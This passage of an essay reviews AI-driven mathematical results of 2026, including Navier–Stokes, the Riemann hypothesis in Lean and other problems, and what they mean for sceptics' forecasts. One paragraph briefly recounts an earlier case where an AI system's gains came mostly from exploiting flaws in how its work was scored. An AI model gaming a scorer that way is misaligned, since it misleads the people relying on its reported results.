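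Todd gave such a result a 7% chance by December 2027. Events with a 7% chance do happen, but a 50% forecast would have put about seven times as much probability on what happened. Todd explains that he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and new insights. That expectation was a mild form of the sceptics' view, and it misled him. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted this kind of progress. Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

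Ruthenis was too optimistic about FrontierMath itself. Ruthenis mostly expected AI to beat it by the end of 2025, reasoning that the problems weren't that difficult, but allowed that it might take years. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% nine months later. Ruthenis could expect AI to beat this benchmark quickly because, on the pattern-based view, doing so would show little.

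### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Millennium problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in finite time. The official wording allows for an example in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

Two Spanish-based mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed a way to build such examples. As the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes it, they repeatedly add small, rapidly varying corrections to an existing flow. The slower parts of the flow amplify each correction exponentially until it takes over, just in time for the next. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the method was incomplete because, although each layer needs only a smooth force, infinitely many layers together could need a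 rough one, which the prize rules don't allow.

AI helped two competing teams get past this. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used several companies' models to do it for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They announced their result late on 7 September 2026, after most of a year of slow progress and a breakthrough in August. About twelve hours later, OpenAI announced that its system had done it for Navier–Stokes.

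OpenAI's staff helped direct the AI agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the staff began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. They gave groups of agents different versions of each problem, telling some to prove that flows stay smooth and others to find a counterexample. Nearly 100 agents settled an easier question about the Euler equations in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also encouraged different approaches and used another AI tool to pass the most useful ideas between groups.

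The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. They had a proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine.

How much the agents discovered for themselves is disputed. They could read a stored copy of the internet, and Quanta Magazine concludes that both teams relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Scientific American reports that Bubeck acknowledged a similarity to Buckmaster and Alpöge's method but emphatically denied that their work had influenced OpenAI's. The company says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's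 use of its products helped to improve its models. Even if that happened, the only proof that could have leaked was an unverified one for an easier version of the Navier–Stokes problem.

Critics also thought OpenAI had solved the less interesting problem. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, called the outside force a loophole and reported a new proof that OpenAI's method could never work without it. This objection became much weaker within two months. On 20 November, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved the version without a force, again with heavy use of AI. They used a different method, one of those experts had considered likely to work. They started with a computed approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales,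 then proved that an exact solution lies nearby.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. The hypothesis is from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. In the version that Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives for outsiders, the primes are spread about as evenly as if each whole number *x* had an independent chance of 1/ln *x* of being prime. If π(*n*) is the number of primes up to *n*, then for some constant *C*,

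|π(*n*) − ∫₂ⁿ d*x*/ln *x*| ≤ *C* √*n* ln *n*

AI had already proved a weaker result, that the relevant zeros lie within 3/8 of the line where the hypothesis places them. That replaces √*n*, or *n*^(1/2), with *n*^(7/8) in the bound. The night before the full proof came out, someone at dinner asked Aaronson whether it was still several years away, and he told them not to be sure of such things any more.

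The proof exists only as Lean code. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its shared mathematics library, expressed "full confidence" in the proof. They confirmed that the library states the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo and found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

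Claude had a lot of human help. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays Quanta Magazine's account that an expert guided months of repeated work with Claude. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Nobody yet understands the whole argument, and Aaronson expects that understanding it will take years. Tao's first impression is that the argument uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a vast network of links between number theory and other parts of mathematics.

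The results that needed the least help are less famous. In October 2026, OpenAI released several hundred results at once, and Torres notes that most came from a single prompt. One was an algorithm for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Its running time grows as *n* (log *n*)^0.9999999999999. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) doesn't expect anyone to use the algorithm soon, but thinks mathematicians who understood the ideas in the 372 papers could do many new things with them.

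AI models solved two more old problems in the first days of December. Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself. An internal model found an operator with no such subspace, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument. Two days later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the standard four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

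### Could the solutions have been in the training data?

In the account that Ruthenis adapted from Cole Wyeth, an LLM can solve problems whose solutions were in its training data, and problems very close to those. Nobody had solved any of these problems, so the models can't have retrieved a solution. The account can be right only if the solutions were close to something in the data.

The forced Navier–Stokes result fits this account best, since human mathematicians had supplied the method and one obstacle remained. The Riemann hypothesis fits much worse. Its proof apparently draws on a large part of modern number theory, and generations of experts who knew that material had failed to assemble it into a proof. If "very close" includes any theorem that follows from known results by a long enough argument, it includes almost everything mathematicians do, and the account no longer predicts that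 models will fail at anything in particular.

Ruthenis allowed that the essay could be wrong about this, but the essay also predicted that reports of AI models innovating by themselves would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. It described what had gone wrong in three earlier reports. In one, most of the improvements came from exploiting flaws in how the work was scored. In another, scientists had chosen a problem they knew was ready to be solved, then picked the right hypothesis from the model's list. In the third, the system had produced useless plans that left the hard step for someone else to work out.

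Lean largely rules out the first and third problems, because it rejects a proof with a missing step, and people have checked that the statements are the right ones. With Lean, nobody has to choose the right answer from a list either. The complaint about ripe problems partly applies to Navier–Stokes, where staff chose the target and redirected the agents. It barely applies to the Riemann hypothesis, which hardly anyone would have called ripe, but Claude had months of expert guidance on that problem and so didn't work autonomously. The October results are the most plausibly autonomous. The prediction as a whole has failed, although no single famous result refutes every part of it.

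The essay's proviso is harder to judge. Mathematics isn't literally solved. Aaronson says the most important question left is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, known as P versus NP. But AI has done far more than Ruthenis expected when writing the proviso, which weakens the reasons the essay gave for its other predictions.

### Search with a checker

Some people accept all of these proofs but don't see general reasoning in them. They think AI has become extraordinarily good at searching for combinations of human ideas, in a field that suits it unusually well because a computer can check the answers. People had posed each of the famous problems long before, so none of the proofs required AI to decide which questions were worth asking. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that people still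 set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results.

The mathematician Nestor Guillen offers a warmer version of this view in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (2026). He wrote most of the essay before the Navier–Stokes announcement, and argued that mathematicians should take communal pride in an interesting new idea from an LLM. He felt vindicated when Buckmaster gave so much of the credit to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

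"Search" can mean trying every possible sequence of moves or trying only the promising ones. The twenty-step proof in the earlier example had 10²⁰ possible sequences. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. Even if every token had tested a whole sequence, they would have covered only about one in 800 million of those sequences, and a Navier–Stokes proof has far more than twenty steps. Lean can reject an invalid step, but it doesn't identify which valid steps lead toward a proof, so the agents must have been good at choosing promising moves.

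Benson-Tilsen doubted that models could get this sense from published mathematics, but they evidently acquired a good deal of it, perhaps through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This is strong evidence against the claim that they only recall solutions, but weaker evidence about fields without checkable answers, where models can't be trained this way.

It also doesn't show that models form new concepts, the ability Benson-Tilsen cares about most. Mathematicians may soon be able to tell. Rubinstein has begun a human-readable guide to the Riemann proof with the help of three companies' models. The guide's second version, dated 22 November, reduced the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it had yet to prove in ordinary mathematical language. If a full account contains definitions that number theorists adopt for their own work, the proof will count against Benson-Tilsen's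 prediction that LLMs wouldn't invent many such concepts by themselves within a few years, though Alpöge's guidance would complicate that conclusion. The invariant subspace paper may be a cleaner test, because it is five pages long and people can read it now, and a proof that short is more likely to rest on an idea than on the amount of work put into it.

Working mathematicians also report that AI helps more with some tasks than others. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates a productivity gain of about 50%, even though AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours. Doing maths includes thinking of theorems, proving them and explaining them clearly, and AI is still pretty bad at some of these. Some of the work left to humans doesn't require long training, however. According to VentureBeat, a 16-year-old student running her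 own AI pipeline on a laptop produced some of November's solutions to open problems in combinatorics.

Calling all this "only search" can be a way of raising the standard after AI has met it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium problem. He has no patience with people who drop each test once AI passes it and promise to reconsider after the next. His criticism applies to anyone who once treated such a proof as decisive, but not to Benson-Tilsen, who said in 2025, before AI had solved any of these problems, that the missing ability was forming concepts.

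### Who changed their minds

Patel's forecast changed most clearly. On 13 November he brought his date for superintelligence forward to 2030, and one of his main reasons was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. He also expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

Patel still thinks LLMs lack important learning abilities, but he saw AI transform mathematics without them and concluded that it could do the same to AI research. In the two-branch model, he became more optimistic about how fast the missing ideas will arrive. His argument depends on how similar AI research is to mathematics. Lean can check definitively whether a proof is correct, whereas an AI company's tests of a training method are slow, expensive and noisy. In experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, agents given a research question but no such checker gave up on good ideas too early.

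Others changed their forecasts that month because of METR's report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the shift was in the right direction but overdue, because the AI companies had been describing their own acceleration for months. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. When many people revise their forecasts after reading the same report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

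Opinions had moved the other way in 2025. A senior staff member at an AI company told 80,000 Hours that his timeline had lengthened that year. He had thought that reasoning skills might spread from checkable tasks to everything else, which would have allowed very fast progress. He came to believe that this was basically ruled out, in line with the sceptics' best prediction.

The results alone don't show that Ruthenis, Wyeth, Benson-Tilsen, Chollet or Marcus has done the same. Ruthenis wrote that solved mathematics might invalidate the other predictions, which is weaker than a promise to drop them. Benson-Tilsen's test is about new concepts, and Chollet's is about tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Each of them could accept every proof of 2026 and keep a long timeline without contradicting their earlier writing. That would be harder for Marcus, because he called the forecast of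 such results a fantasy.
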